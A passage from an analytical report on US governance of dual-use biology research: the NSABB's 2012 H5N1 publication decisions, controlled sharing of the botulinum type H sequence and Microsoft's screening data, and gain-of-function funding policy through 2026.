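Some of that information was in the revised manuscripts. In her slides *Dual Use Research of Concern* (2012), Amy Patterson, the NIH's associate director for science policy, wrote that the authors had added data from work done before the pause and clarified the original findings, notably on how lethal Fouchier's virus was. That clarification may well have changed some votes on his paper, but it cannot explain the reversal on Kawaoka's, since the members already knew in January that Kawaoka's virus was not highly pathogenic.

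The board also saw unpublished findings about how H5N1 was evolving in the wild. The majority said these strengthened the case that knowing specific mutations would help surveillance. Such findings would have supported publishing both papers, so they fit the votes better. But the board did not describe them publicly, so outsiders at the time could not check how important they were.

Michael Osterholm, an infectious disease specialist on the board who voted against publishing Fouchier's paper, thought the classified briefing had influenced many of his colleagues. Nobody outside the room can check whether it did, or whether its contents justified that influence.

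The board also lost the middle option, which was to publish the papers with some details redacted. Maher reports in *Bias Accusation Rattles U.S. Biosecurity Board that OK'd Mutant Flu Publications* that officials had concluded before the meeting that redaction would be too difficult, which in effect left members to choose between publishing everything and publishing nothing. The board's written instructions did ask "to what extent" the authors should communicate the work, and officials told members that they were still exploring ways to share details selectively. But Berns, who had found the case so frightening, said in *One Study, Two Paths* that the board "couldn't make redaction work" because there was no good international system for passing on the details and no agency was willing to run one.

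The loss of the option to publish the papers without their methods explains the pattern of votes better than any of the new science does. Suppose a member favors that option for both papers in December and learns in March that it is impossible. The member must now choose between full publication and complete suppression, which is fairly easy for Kawaoka's milder virus but hard enough for Fouchier's that reasonable people will split. The votes could have shifted this way even if no member had changed their estimate of the danger. Most members probably did change it somewhat, but the unanimous reversal on Kawaoka's paper is hard to explain otherwise.

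It also affects how much weight the March result can carry as a precedent. The board changed its position at least partly because the remedy it preferred turned out not to exist, though people often cite the case as one in which a board was alarmed at first and then reassured by the evidence.

### Osterholm's letter and the NIH's reply

On 12 April, Osterholm sent Patterson a six-page letter about the March meeting, with copies to the rest of the board. Someone leaked it to *Science* and *Nature*. Osterholm's main charge was that the agenda and list of speakers had been "designed to produce the outcome that occurred". He added that he was not alleging a sinister motive. He thought the officials were more concerned with getting the government out of a dilemma than with a careful analysis of risks and benefits.

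Patterson answered on 25 April. The NIH at first refused to give journalists her letter, but released it in May after sharing it with Congress. The account of the exchange below is based on two CIDRAP News reports, *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision* (2012) and *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* (2012). Osterholm directed the research centre that publishes CIDRAP News, but the reports give Patterson's side at length.

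| Osterholm's charge | Patterson's reply |
|---|---|
| The meeting gave a "one-sided" picture of the risks and benefits. | The agenda aimed only at a rigorous discussion. Members received a draft on 21 March, and staff found no comments from Osterholm. |
| Officials asked the board to reconsider its earlier advice. | The board's task was to judge revised manuscripts and new data, not the original versions. |
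| The technical experts did similar research and had a stake in the result. No disinterested expert explained whether people with little skill could repeat the work. | The board's members were themselves experts, chosen for their impartiality. They discussed this question at length, and most judged that the data were not enabling. |
| Senior flu experts were missing, although Osterholm had tried to get them invited. | The NIH had received no suggestions from him. |
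| Nobody spoke for the people who track and control H5N1 on the front line. | An official from the US Department of Agriculture and a WHO assistant director-general represented them. |
| The security briefing was "useless". It ignored careless scientists who might repeat the work in unsafe laboratories, and eco-terrorists who might infect pigs. | Patterson could not discuss its contents. Several agencies gave it, and many members called it "thorough and helpful". |
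| The decision "kicked the can down the road" to the next manuscript. | Osterholm was confusing a narrow task with a larger policy question, on which the government was already working. |

Patterson's strongest reply concerns the draft agenda. A member who believes a meeting is unbalanced should say so when the draft arrives, and if Osterholm did not, he lost the best chance to correct it. The two contradict each other about the missing experts. According to Maher's account of the letter, Osterholm had recommended several people who were not invited, but Patterson said her office had received no suggestions from him.

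Other replies don't answer Osterholm's complaint that the outside experts had an interest in the result. Even if the board's own members were impartial, they relied on those experts for information. A senior WHO official was also an odd choice to represent frontline workers, and added little balance because the WHO's own meeting had supported full publication six weeks earlier.

It is unclear whether a different agenda would have changed the result. Six members heard the same speakers and voted no, which suggests that the meeting left members able to judge for themselves. Ehrlich, another dissenter, called Osterholm's points "very valid" but still described the debate as robust. But if only three of the twelve members who voted yes had voted no, the board would have tied.

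During the meeting, Fouchier revealed a further finding, not in his paper, that bore on how easily the virus could become transmissible. Osterholm asked how the board would treat a paper that went only slightly beyond the one it had just cleared. His concern was at least partly justified, because a board that judges manuscripts one at a time has no good answer to that question. Each new paper may add little to what is already public even if the series adds a great deal.

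### How independent was the board?

The NIH's public statements called NSABB "an independent expert committee". The five questions from the start of this discussion give a less flattering picture.

The health secretary appointed the board's members and chose its chair, after consulting the agencies that conduct or pay for life-sciences research. These rules are in the Department of Health and Human Services' *National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity Charter* (2012), which took effect a week after the March vote. The NIH, which had funded both experiments, is part of the secretary's department.

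The department also paid for the board, and the NIH supplied its staff. The 2012 charter estimated running costs at $152,798 a year, plus $388,334 for four staff-years of support. Patterson, who answered Osterholm's complaint about the meeting, was both the board's executive director and a senior NIH official, and was therefore responsible to both the board and the funder.

The NIH had almost complete control over the agenda. An NIH employee had to call or approve every meeting and approve every agenda, and could adjourn a meeting whenever they judged that to be in the public interest. The board could not take up a worrying project on its own initiative. The rules would therefore have allowed officials to do what Osterholm said they did, which makes his charge plausible even if it is wrong about what happened in March.

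The board was only partly independent of people with a stake in the research. Voting members could not be full-time federal employees, and the charter provided for members with a conflict of interest to stand aside. The voting members included a retired judge, lawyers and biosafety specialists as well as microbiologists. But representatives of federal agencies joined the discussion as non-voting members. One was Anthony Fauci, who directed the NIH institute that had funded the research. Ehrlich calls this an inherent conflict, since an agency that thought a project important enough to fund has a stake in seeing the results published.

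Finally, the advice bound nobody. It had effect because HHS endorsed it and the journals chose to wait.

The board's earlier advice is strong evidence that this dependence did not decide the outcome. In the autumn of 2011 the same board, with the same staff and funder, had unanimously advised against publishing the funder's research in full, and HHS had agreed. A captive board would not have given that advice. But the structure made the reversal impossible to trust fully. When a board changes its mind after a closed meeting that the funder organized, partly on the basis of secret evidence, outsiders cannot tell whether its reasons were good or merely convenient.

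The secrecy also harmed the board's members. Ehrlich writes that they had sworn confidentiality and could not reply when the board's credibility was damaged by leaks, some of them inaccurate, and by commentary from people who had not read the manuscripts.

Ehrlich concluded that the government should replace the board with a presidential commission. The commission would have its own staff and budget, call its own meetings and set its own agenda, and a funding agency could take only a limited part in discussions of research it had paid for. These changes would fix most of the board's problems with funding, agenda-setting and conflicts of interest. They would do less about appointments, since agencies that fund research would still nominate some of the members. Ehrlich left open whether the commission's view should bind an agency.

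In NSABB's later charter, however, the estimate for staff support has fallen from four staff-years to 0.2, or $43,539, which is about one day a week of one person's time. An NIH employee still prepares and approves every agenda. The health secretary signed the charter in April 2024, and it runs for two years unless renewed. It appears on NIH's *National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB)* page, which lists five voting members, although the charter allows 25, and shows no meeting since November 2024. The non-voting members include Jeffery Taubenberger, acting director of the institute that Fauci once led and an author of one of the 1918 flu papers that the board cleared in 2005.

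At that November 2024 meeting, the government gave the board the new task of recommending how to handle AI models and datasets that could help someone design a dangerous pathogen, including how developers should test them and decide on their release (Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, *Department of Health and Human Services Names Rachel Levinson as Chair*, 2025). This is a much larger task than judging two papers, and a fifth of one employee's time is very little support for it.

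### Review before the paper exists

The board's majority and minority agreed that the danger of the work had been identified too late. The board had said for years that researchers and funders should identify dangerous work early, and it repeated in its March findings that they should not first do so when the research was finished, "let alone when a manuscript is ready for publication". On the first day of the meeting, the government issued a policy requiring agencies to look for such projects among those they funded.

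Ehrlich thinks someone should have flagged these two studies from the start. An expert report in 2004 and the board's own report in 2007 had each listed seven kinds of experiment that deserved special scrutiny, and in Ehrlich's view this research clearly belonged on the list. No one had planned how to communicate the results if the experiments succeeded. By the time the board met, Fouchier had told a conference about his result, and many flu researchers had already seen the papers, according to Richard Ebright, a Rutgers University biologist whom Butler interviewed.

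Early review is difficult because nobody knows in advance what an experiment will find. The board therefore wanted researchers, institutions and funders to keep reviewing the work, from the first idea through to every talk and paper. Ehrlich similarly proposed that scientists attest to a new review each time their funder assesses the project.

Checking early also allows remedies that a manuscript review cannot. In its November 2012 draft, NSABB suggested that if someone raised the problem during planning, a team might answer the same scientific question by a less dangerous method. By the autumn of 2011, the laboratories had already made the altered viruses, and the board could advise only on what the researchers should disclose about them.

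## Can dangerous details be shared only with those who need them?

In December 2011, the biosecurity board wanted the H5N1 papers redacted, but it also wanted someone to store the missing details and pass them to the scientists and health officials who could use them. *Nature* and *Science* had made this sharing a condition, and Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist on the board, said in GBH's *Bird Flu Studies Mired In Export Control Law Limbo* (2012) that the government had led members to believe there would be a system for it.

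### Why need-to-know sharing failed in 2012

Export-control law was the most awkward obstacle. The US Commerce Department controls the export of listed technologies, including many dangerous pathogens and toxins and technical information about them. Basic science is normally exempt as "fundamental research". But according to the Congressional Research Service's *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks*, researchers must ordinarily publish the work and share it broadly to qualify, and nobody may review it before publication except to protect patents or commercial secrets.

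Limiting the flu details to people with a need to know therefore put the exemption at risk. Without it, an American team might need a licence to send its methods to a flu laboratory abroad. It might also need one to show them to a foreign graduate student in the same building, because the law treats sharing such information with a foreigner inside the United States as a "deemed export". Violators can face fines or prison.

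Perversely, the researchers could more easily tell the whole world than a few trusted colleagues in other countries. Export Law Blog's *Bird Flu Research Flies Into Export Laws, Crashes, Then Burns* (2012) suggests that nobody had noticed this when choosing the need-to-know plan. The Dutch government then argued that publishing the research could not undo the earlier decision to restrict it, so Ron Fouchier still needed a licence. That April, Fouchier told a London conference that he could not share the full details, according to CIDRAP's *Export controls still blocking publication of Fouchier's H5N1 study*.

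Whether the law made sharing impossible is less clear, because governments can grant licences. Six scientists, several of them current or former NSABB members, recalled in Casadevall, Enquist and colleagues' *Redaction of Sensitive Data in the Publication of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2013) that officials had told NSABB the papers could only be published in full or not at all, partly because of export controls. NSABB's own record is less definite, and describes officials as still looking for a way to share the details selectively.

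Even without export law, someone would have had to decide what to restrict, store it, judge present and future applicants, and stop recipients from passing the details on. The Congressional Research Service, which listed these problems, thought that enough federal money might solve them, and pointed out that the government already vetted scientists who handle the most dangerous pathogens. That seems right, and it suggests that the main failure was a lack of preparation. Officials had a little over three months to design a worldwide system while two journals waited.

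Even with a working system for restricted sharing, the board might still have changed its original advice. In *Testimony of Dr. Paul S. Keim* (2012), the board's acting chair told the Senate that many members left the classified briefing thinking that full publication would not appreciably increase the risk of misuse, and that withholding the papers would probably have bad political consequences. But one member told CTV News that the board would have preferred redaction if it had been feasible.

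Members on both sides of the vote said a system for controlled access was critically needed. *Science*'s editors supported an international system, but *Nature*'s editors decided that in future they would not consider redacting key details or limiting access to them.

### The botulinum sequence

The next case was the supposedly new botulinum toxin that Stephen Arnon's team at the California Department of Public Health had found in a sample from a baby with botulism. *A Novel Strain of Clostridium botulinum* (Barash and Arnon) reported that existing antitoxins had failed in a mouse test. *Molecular characterization of a novel botulinum neurotoxin type H gene* (Dover, Barash and colleagues, 2014) described the gene without giving its sequence. The *Journal of Infectious Diseases* put both papers online in October 2013 and planned to add the sequence once someone had made an antitoxin.

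The sequence stayed out of public databases for 14 months, with no known leak. Casadevall and colleagues praised the journal for doing what the board had wanted for the flu papers, but they also asked how responsible scientists would get the missing data. Providing that access turned out to be the main weakness of the arrangement.

#### Who had approved the decision?

In May 2012 Arnon discussed the toxin with officials from the NIH, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the Defense Department and the FBI. David Hooper, one of the journal's editors, said in Scientific American's *Researchers Keep Mum on Botulism Discovery* that the editors would have been uncomfortable about redacting without the agencies' opinions. But Korch (2014), in *Clarification Regarding Novel Clostridium botulinum Toxin*, wrote on behalf of the health department that the government had not seen the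 manuscripts, had no authority to approve them and had not recommended withholding the sequence. NSABB was not involved. So the author had proposed withholding the sequence, and the editors had agreed partly because they mistakenly believed there had been an outside review.

NPR's *Who's Protecting Whom From Deadly Toxin* (2014) quotes one of the journal's own reviewers, who agreed that the sequence was too risky to release immediately but advised the authors to instead wait a year or two and publish everything after someone had developed countermeasures. Fouchier also favoured waiting, and pointed out that laboratories could not use the redacted papers to recognize the new strain.

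No one seems to have examined the export-control problem. Casadevall and colleagues knew of no formal review by the departments that enforce those laws, and Hooper said the paperwork from Arnon's discussions had raised no such concern.

#### Who could get the details?

Federal officials mainly wanted the bacterium itself, to test antitoxins against it. According to NPR, the CDC first asked for it in 2011 and received it in January 2014. In September 2012, an NIH official wrote to Arnon that he would "simply declare defeat" if the letters continued without result.

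Other specialists were also unsuccessful. Andreas Rummel of Hannover Medical School argued that even part of the sequence would improve diagnostic tests. He says Arnon told him to search Google for Iran and botulinum toxin. Eric Johnson of the University of Wisconsin-Madison could not get the strain or the sequence either, although his laboratory already operated under federal controls for the most dangerous agents. In *Validity of Botulinum Neurotoxin Serotype H* (2014), Johnson objected to the missing data and argued that the toxin was probably a hybrid of two known types. The journal's editors replied that they had never meant to keep the data from reputable scientists.

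Johnson was largely right. When the CDC and Wisconsin researchers finally tested the strain, the antitoxin in the national stockpile worked. Robert Tauxe of the CDC explains why in Connecticut Public's *Worries About Unusual Botulinum Toxin Prove Unfounded*. One part of the toxin cuts a protein in nerve cells, and the immune system mostly recognizes a larger part that holds the cutting part. The new toxin's larger part closely resembled type A's, so antibodies against type A blocked the new toxin. The California team may have got a different result because it used an older and weaker antitoxin, although the CDC scientist who suggested this to CIDRAP called it a guess.

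Scientists at the Food and Drug Administration sequenced the bacterium themselves and made the sequence public in December 2014, in Gonzalez-Escalona, Thirunavukkarasu and colleagues' *Draft Genome Sequence of Bivalent Clostridium botulinum Strain IBCA10-7060*, which Rummel co-authored. They had consulted the CDC, whose then-unpublished results made release look less risky. The California team itself published the complete genome in 2021, in Dover, Barash and colleagues' *Closed Genome Sequence of Clostridium botulinum Strain IBCA10-7060 Type Bh*, and still called the toxin type H.

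Arnon had reason to be careful with one of the most poisonous substances known. An army scientist who had wanted the strain told NPR that he respected Arnon's judgment, though he would not say whether it was right. But Arnon alone was deciding which of his peers could check his own discovery. Keim had signed the 2013 article praising the redaction, but by 2015 he thought that other laboratories could have received the strain sooner and should have received the sequence in confidence, under contract. He proposed that a third party without a conflict of interest hold such data, or that a "sunset clause" require its eventual release.

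### The IBBIS scheme

IBBIS guards Microsoft's DNA-screening data under an arrangement close to Keim's first proposal. Microsoft's researchers had found that most of the toxins they redesigned on a computer with AI might slip past the screening. According to Microsoft's *Researchers find and help fix a hidden biosecurity threat*, they and their partners worked discreetly for ten months on a fix, and *Science* published their paper in October 2025.

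Microsoft describes a system that sorts material into several tiers by hazard, with low-risk summaries at the bottom. Tiers are useful because someone can check a summary without receiving the redesigned sequences. An expert committee rules on requests and is supposed to approve only legitimate scientists doing relevant research. Those criteria are sensible but leave a lot to the committee's discretion. There seem to be no public figures on how many people have applied, how many the committee has refused or how long decisions take, so outsiders cannot tell whether it is strict, lax or slow.

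Unlike Arnon, IBBIS is not racing the applicants to publish, which is a clear advantage in a custodian. It also has an easier job than a custodian of the flu papers would have had, because the synthesis companies got their fix before publication and the main benefit did not depend on anyone's application succeeding. The benefit of the flu research would have come from health laboratories in many countries knowing which mutations to look for. Microsoft's team also designed its access system while preparing the paper, rather than after a public dispute had begun. The scheme is therefore good evidence that controlled access can work for a small specialist audience, but weak evidence that it would have worked for the flu papers in 2012.

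Others want to extend the approach from data to AI tools for biology. Carter and Butchello (2026) recommend tiered access to such tools in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, a paper for the nonprofit NTI. A month later, NTI's Jaime Yassif wrote that the nonprofit would next define the risk tiers clearly and work on a platform to demonstrate the idea.

### Where each step can fail

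Anyone who runs a scheme for sharing dangerous details selectively has to classify the material, verify the people who ask for it, bind them by contract, secure the copies, log what happens and periodically reconsider the restriction.

Classifying something means judging how dangerous it is before many people have looked at it. NSABB's checklist for the flu papers included the question of whether adequate countermeasures exist. In the botulinum case, the argument for secrecy depended on a wrong answer to that question, and the people who could have shown it was wrong could not get the strain. It would therefore make sense for a custodian to give access first to a few specialists whose job is to test the classification.

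*Verification* can fail by admitting a dangerous person or by refusing an honest one. Suppose that 1,000 people apply and one means harm. A committee that detects 90% of malicious applicants and wrongly refuses 5% of honest ones would have a 90% chance of stopping the dangerous applicant, but would also turn away about 50 honest scientists. That may be worth it if the material could start a pandemic. Those refused would probably include a disproportionate number of researchers from small laboratories in poor countries or with no institution, because an affiliation with a famous university is easier to check. Those laboratories may be the closest to an outbreak. An affiliation also reveals little about intentions, so favouring famous institutions improves security less than it appears to.

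A custodian can reduce this bias by accepting other evidence, such as references or a record of safe work, and by letting refused applicants appeal to a different person. Official vetting like that for dangerous pathogens would also help, but only in countries that have it. Johnson found that vetting is no use if the custodian will not act on it.

Contracts work best on people with a career to lose. They do little against a thief, and penalties cannot undo the release of a sequence that is already online. Honest users present harder cases. A scientist who builds on restricted data will want to publish, and the new paper may reveal the restricted information, so the contract has to specify who reviews it. Scientists also routinely discuss early results at seminars and conferences. If the users are in several countries, the custodian may still have to deal with export licences, because having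 an independent custodian does not by itself restore the exemption for freely shared research.

*Security* gets harder with every copy. Suppose each user has a 1% chance per year of leaking the material through carelessness, theft or intent, and that these risks are independent. The chance of at least one leak among *n* users over *t* years is 1 − 0.99ⁿᵗ. For ten users in one year it is about 10%. For 100 users in one year, or ten users over ten years, it is about 63%. The 1% is only illustrative, but the calculation suggests that controlled access is better at delaying a leak than at preventing one permanently. Where users need only the result of an analysis, a custodian can run it for them instead of handing out copies, much as some AI developers run a model on their own computers.

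The custodian's own copy also needs protection. Arnon worried that hackers would look for the sequence. He told the journal's editors that his team had deleted emails that might contain sensitive information and kept the sequence off its hard drives. Such precautions can conflict with preserving the data for later scientists, a need Casadevall and colleagues had raised. Arnon also feared that anyone could demand the sequence under California's public records law. A private custodian may be less exposed to such demands, but the public then has less power to find out what it does.

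That is one reason to keep a log. A record of who received which version helps investigators trace a leak, and a record of refusals lets an auditor check for favouritism. In the botulinum case, much of what outsiders know about the officials' unsuccessful requests comes from emails that NPR obtained under the same public records law. Each year, a custodian could publish the number of requests and refusals, the waiting times and the reasons for refusal without revealing anything dangerous.

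The last step is to *reconsider*. The journal had made release of the botulinum sequence conditional on an antitoxin becoming available. A suitable antitoxin was already in the national stockpile, but nobody could establish that while the author held the only strain. Someone other than the author therefore needs to test whether a condition for release has been met, and to do so by a set date. Keim's sunset clause goes further by making release automatic. That is reasonable for a toxin that existing medicine may soon counter, but risky for a finding that might still be dangerous in 20 years. For such findings, it seems safer to set a date for a new review and require the custodian to justify any extension.

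Controlling access costs money for as long as the material stays restricted. Journals exist to distribute information and may be unable or unwilling to guard it. An academic laboratory that controls access to its own tool or dataset must keep answering requests after its grant ends, for little professional reward. Microsoft's endowment for IBBIS is meant to solve this problem, but few academics could afford one. If a custodian closes without a successor, the material may disappear or pass to someone who never agreed to protect it. Funders could require a plan at the start that names who would take over the data and sets aside money for the transfer.

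## What do university committees and funding boards review, and what have they stopped?

The boards and editors who handled the flu papers and the botulinum sequence could only review research that was already finished. Since 2012, the US government has tried to identify dangerous biology research earlier, when scientists apply for funding.

### Five policies in fourteen years

During NSABB's March 2012 meeting, the government issued a policy on experiments that might make certain pathogens or toxins deadlier or easier to spread. An agency that found such an experiment among its funded projects could require a plan to reduce the risk. If milder measures were inadequate, the government could classify the research or stop funding it (Federation of American Scientists, 2012).

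A U.S. government policy released in September 2014 required federally funded scientists who studied any of 15 agents, including bird flu and Ebola viruses, to alert their university or other institution to possible misuse of their research, according to The Scientist's *Dangerous Research Regs Released*. The institution had to set up an institutional review entity (IRE) to review these reports. That autumn the government also paused funding for experiments likely to make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous.

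In December 2017, HHS issued rules for resuming funding of such work. They set up a *department-level review*, in which officials above the funding agency judge proposals involving *enhanced potential pandemic pathogens*. *High Risk Research* (2026), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, describes these as pathogens that have been made more transmissible or virulent and could probably spread uncontrollably and kill many people. Lynn Klotz and Greg Koblentz, of a working group at the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, thought the principles were reasonable but wanted a stronger review process.

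The White House overhauled both sets of rules in May 2024. The new version brought more studies under special review but was narrower than a proposal that had alarmed many scientists the year before, according to the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024). Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had long criticized US policy as too lax, gave it an A minus. He found it much clearer than the old guidance but was disappointed that the public would not get detailed information about the risky work (Zimmer and Mueller, 2024). In Senate testimony that July, Wolinetz (2024), a former head of science policy at NIH, called the American system arguably the most rigorous in the world, which may be true of the rules but doesn't show how often they changed what anyone did.

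Universities had little chance to find out how the 2024 policy would work. It was due to start in May 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* explains that in the months before, the new administration was still deciding whether to keep it, and the older rules applied. That May, an executive order suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and called for a new policy, which the White House issued on 20 July 2026.

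### What the 2026 policy forbids

The policy bans funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and lets agencies fund "potential" research of this kind only after the national board, the ITPRB, has reviewed it. It also bars federal money for life-sciences research in countries of concern, such as China, and requires agencies to check that laboratories in other foreign countries meet American safety standards.

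A project must meet two conditions to count as dangerous. It must seek, achieve or run a substantial risk of one of seven outcomes, and it must be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences". The seven outcomes are:

1. making an agent more harmful
2. weakening immunity or vaccines against it
3. making it resist treatment or escape detection
4. making it more stable or easier to spread
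5. changing which hosts or tissues it infects
6. making hosts more susceptible to it
7. recreating an agent that has died out

Both ferret studies of 2011 would probably be ineligible today. So would the reconstruction of the 1918 flu virus.

The list alone would cover much harmless work. A "biological agent" can be any microbe or toxin that harms a living thing or even spoils food or equipment. Laboratories also routinely adapt human viruses to mice to test drugs, which changes the hosts the viruses can infect. Reviewers therefore have to rely mostly on the condition about serious consequences to identify dangerous projects. The US Government's examples of such consequences include a surge in hospital admissions and lost trade in a farm commodity. Its definition adds that the harm "could include an information hazard", so a project might count as dangerous partly because of what readers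 would learn from it.

Whether research is forbidden or a board may clear it depends on how likely a listed outcome is. The policy forbids projects that run a "substantial risk" of one. A "potential" project, which a board may clear, is one where relevant experts see a "non-trivial likelihood" of such an outcome. A project whose bad outcome is possible but highly unlikely needs no special review. The policy attaches no numbers to these phrases, so experts could disagree about whether a 5% chance of making a virus more transmissible is substantial or merely non-trivial, and therefore about whether the work is eligible for funding.

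It is also unclear how much benefits count. The ITPRB must receive a full assessment of risks and benefits, but its stated purpose is to ensure that a project falls outside the forbidden class. According to a footnote, reviewers should weigh a project's contribution to medicines and vaccines against the harm. A large enough benefit may take a project out of the forbidden class, or benefits may matter only for projects near the boundary. The agencies will have to settle this in their guidance.

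Lipsitch, who had liked the 2024 version, thought the effects of the new one could "range from too permissive to too restrictive", according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. The American Society for Microbiology worried more about restriction. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, argued in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the country should pay for safer facilities and training instead of risking a ban on research that helps detect and treat disease.

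### How a proposal moves through the system

Suppose a university virologist wants NIH money to study why the H5N1 virus found in American dairy cows infects some mammals more easily than others. The work might change which animals the virus can infect, one of the seven outcomes.

The virologist first attests in writing to whether the project is safe, and must consider informational and "epistemic" risks as well as biological ones. A university official then certifies that the application is accurate and truthful. If the virologist attests that the project is safe, it proceeds as an ordinary application unless NIH staff disagree. Agencies must also look for dangerous projects that applicants failed to identify.

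If the virologist attests that the research might be dangerous, the virologist and the university's IRE write an initial risk-benefit analysis before the application goes in. Outside scientists judge the proposal's merit as usual. If NIH is then considering funding it, the virologist and the IRE write a full assessment and a *risk mitigation plan*. The plan must explain how the team will change its experiments to keep them from becoming forbidden research. It may also cover computer security, laboratory access, and early notice to a journal's publisher.

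NIH forwards these documents to the ITPRB, which can ask for more information. Intelligence, defence and law enforcement agencies can also add what they know. The ITPRB should make its recommendation within 90 days "to the extent practicable". The policy does not specify whether NIH could fund the project against the board's advice.

A faster review, with a target of 30 days, is available for public-health or agricultural emergencies and for work that is critical to national security. Agency heads may request it only if the potential benefits exceed the potential risks, so they have to judge in advance much of what the reviewers are supposed to determine.

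After funding begins, the IRE checks at least once a year that the team is following its plan. The virologist must also watch for unexpected results. If the virus seems to be turning into something the policy forbids, the virologist must stop work immediately and tell NIH, the IRE and the university official within 24 hours.

The virologist can lose the grant and up to five years of eligibility for failing to recognize such a result, not only for failing to report it. The policy also makes compliance material to the government's decision to pay under the False Claims Act, a law that penalizes people who obtain federal money by false statements. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, objected that researchers may be unable to predict what an experiment will produce, since they run it to find out. Her comment appears in 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese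 translation of a news report in *Science*.

These penalties give the virologist a reason to attest that almost anything might be dangerous, because a missed danger could end a career while a false alarm means some months of paperwork. Some over-reporting would be useful, since the old rules relied heavily on scientists to raise their own cases. Too much would overload the ITPRB with harmless proposals, and some researchers would choose another subject. The public would never hear about those abandoned projects, so this loss is almost impossible to measure.

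Another weakness of this route is that the ITPRB judges a project largely from documents that the applicant and their university wrote. Its members can ask questions, and the intelligence agencies may know things the university doesn't. But if the virologist and the IRE both overlooked a way the experiment could go wrong, it will not be in the documents.

### The committee down the corridor

An IRE must have at least five qualified members, none of whom may have a conflict of interest with the research under review. Universities are otherwise largely free to choose the members. The policy encourages them to include people from the local community, but some leave them out. According to UNT Health's *Institutional Review Entity Charter* (2026), the Texas institution's IRE consists of members of its biosafety committee, but not the community members who must sit on that committee. Under Columbia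 University's *IBRAC Charge*, an executive vice president sets up the IRE as an ad hoc committee.

Such a committee consists mostly of colleagues of the researcher it is reviewing. Even if no member has a stake in the experiment, they all work for an employer that wants the grant. The 2026 policy partly offsets this, because the government may treat a researcher's violation as the university's own. A university that approves one reckless project could face the same ban on federal life-sciences funding and lose far more than the grant is worth. Under these rules, committees may therefore be more likely to be too cautious than too lenient, at least at universities with a lot of funding to lose.

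Colleagues also have advantages over a distant board, because they may know the laboratory, its equipment and its safety record, and can talk to the team when an experiment changes halfway through. NIH officials told GAO that they would not fund a proposal that the local committee had rejected, which in effect gave the committee a veto. GAO's audit also found that committees at the CDC and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which do their own research, can ask scientists to revise a project and resubmit it. Local committees may settle many problems without anyone outside hearing of them.

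NIH has begun to open universities' biosafety committees to public view. Since June 2025 it has expected universities to post the minutes of these committees' meetings, and it publishes the members' names. NIH's *Request for Comment* (August 2026) proposed extending the committees' oversight from altered genetic material to all biohazards. By contrast, an IRE need only keep records that demonstrate compliance. Universities could publish a yearly count of the projects their IREs cleared, changed and refused without revealing anything dangerous, and the policy could easily have required them to.

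There is little evidence on how well universities coped with the 2024 policy, and any such evidence would be hard to interpret because the policy was so short-lived. University documents give some idea of the burden. UNT Health approved its revised charter on 29 January 2026, less than six months before the White House replaced the rules the charter was written to satisfy. Columbia divides the review of dangerous gain-of-function work among its IRE and two other committees. Universities now have until 16 January 2027 to set up an IRE that meets the new policy and to start annual training for researchers. A large university can adapt its existing arrangements, but a small college with one microbiology laboratory may struggle to find five qualified people who don't work with the applicant.

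### The national board

The ITPRB is supposed to correct for the closeness of the local committees. Its members must cover fields from microbiology and clinical medicine to cybersecurity, ethics and law enforcement. They will include both officials and outside experts, but the policy doesn't set the proportion or the total number, so a board with two outside experts and a dozen officials would satisfy it.

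A funding agency will no longer be the only federal body to judge a proposal it likes, but it will still make the final decision. Jay Bhattacharya, the director of NIH, was therefore only half right when he wrote in the Wall Street Journal that funding agencies would no longer be able to mark their own homework.

The ITPRB should at least be easier to scrutinize than the department-level review it replaces. It names its members and must report publicly every year on its recommendations, though it may leave out sensitive details. In 2023, GAO recommended that HHS tell the public more about who took part in the earlier review, what expertise they had and how they applied their criteria. HHS had not done so by December 2025.

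The board's random audits of attestations that a project is safe are a fairly weak deterrent. The policy caps audits at 25% of attestations and sets no minimum, so a researcher who files one false attestation has at most a one-in-four chance of being audited, and perhaps much less. Random sampling would be more useful for estimating how many dangerous projects the system misses.

Suppose the board audits 1,000 of these attestations and finds no errors. If 0.3% of all attestations were wrong, the chance of finding none would be 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the board could be fairly confident that the true rate was below 0.3%. But if researchers had filed 20,000 attestations, there could still be up to 60 missed projects. The board would be more likely to find them if it chose some audits deliberately, for example from laboratories that work on respiratory viruses. The calculation also assumes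 that auditors will notice what is wrong with a misleading application.

The 90-day deadline for setting up the ITPRB fell on 18 October 2026. *Science* gave the date as 26 October, apparently counting from NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice it issued eight days after the policy. The deadline for the agencies' guidance is less clear, because one passage of the policy allows 120 days and another 180. NIH used the shorter period, which ended on 17 November.

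Neither the board nor NIH's guidance seems to have appeared by mid-November. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of rule changes for its researchers, includes NIH notices issued as late as 16 November, but it still told institutions to watch for guidance on gain-of-function research. It also described the affected projects as paused, and the pause is supposed to end only when both the guidance and the board are in place.

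NIH says it can put the projects it has flagged through the new process once the pause ends. It flagged 40 in 2025 and has since paused at least several more. The ITPRB may therefore begin with more cases than the department-level review handled in over seven years.

### Four referrals

From 2018 to July 2025, NIH referred four projects for department-level review. Researchers modified three of the projects, or removed parts of them, to make them acceptable to HHS, which did not fund the fourth. For two of the four, the reviewers recommended changes that would increase the benefits and reduce the risks, but found no safer method that could answer the same scientific question. These figures come from an HHS website that GAO examined for its January 2026 audit.

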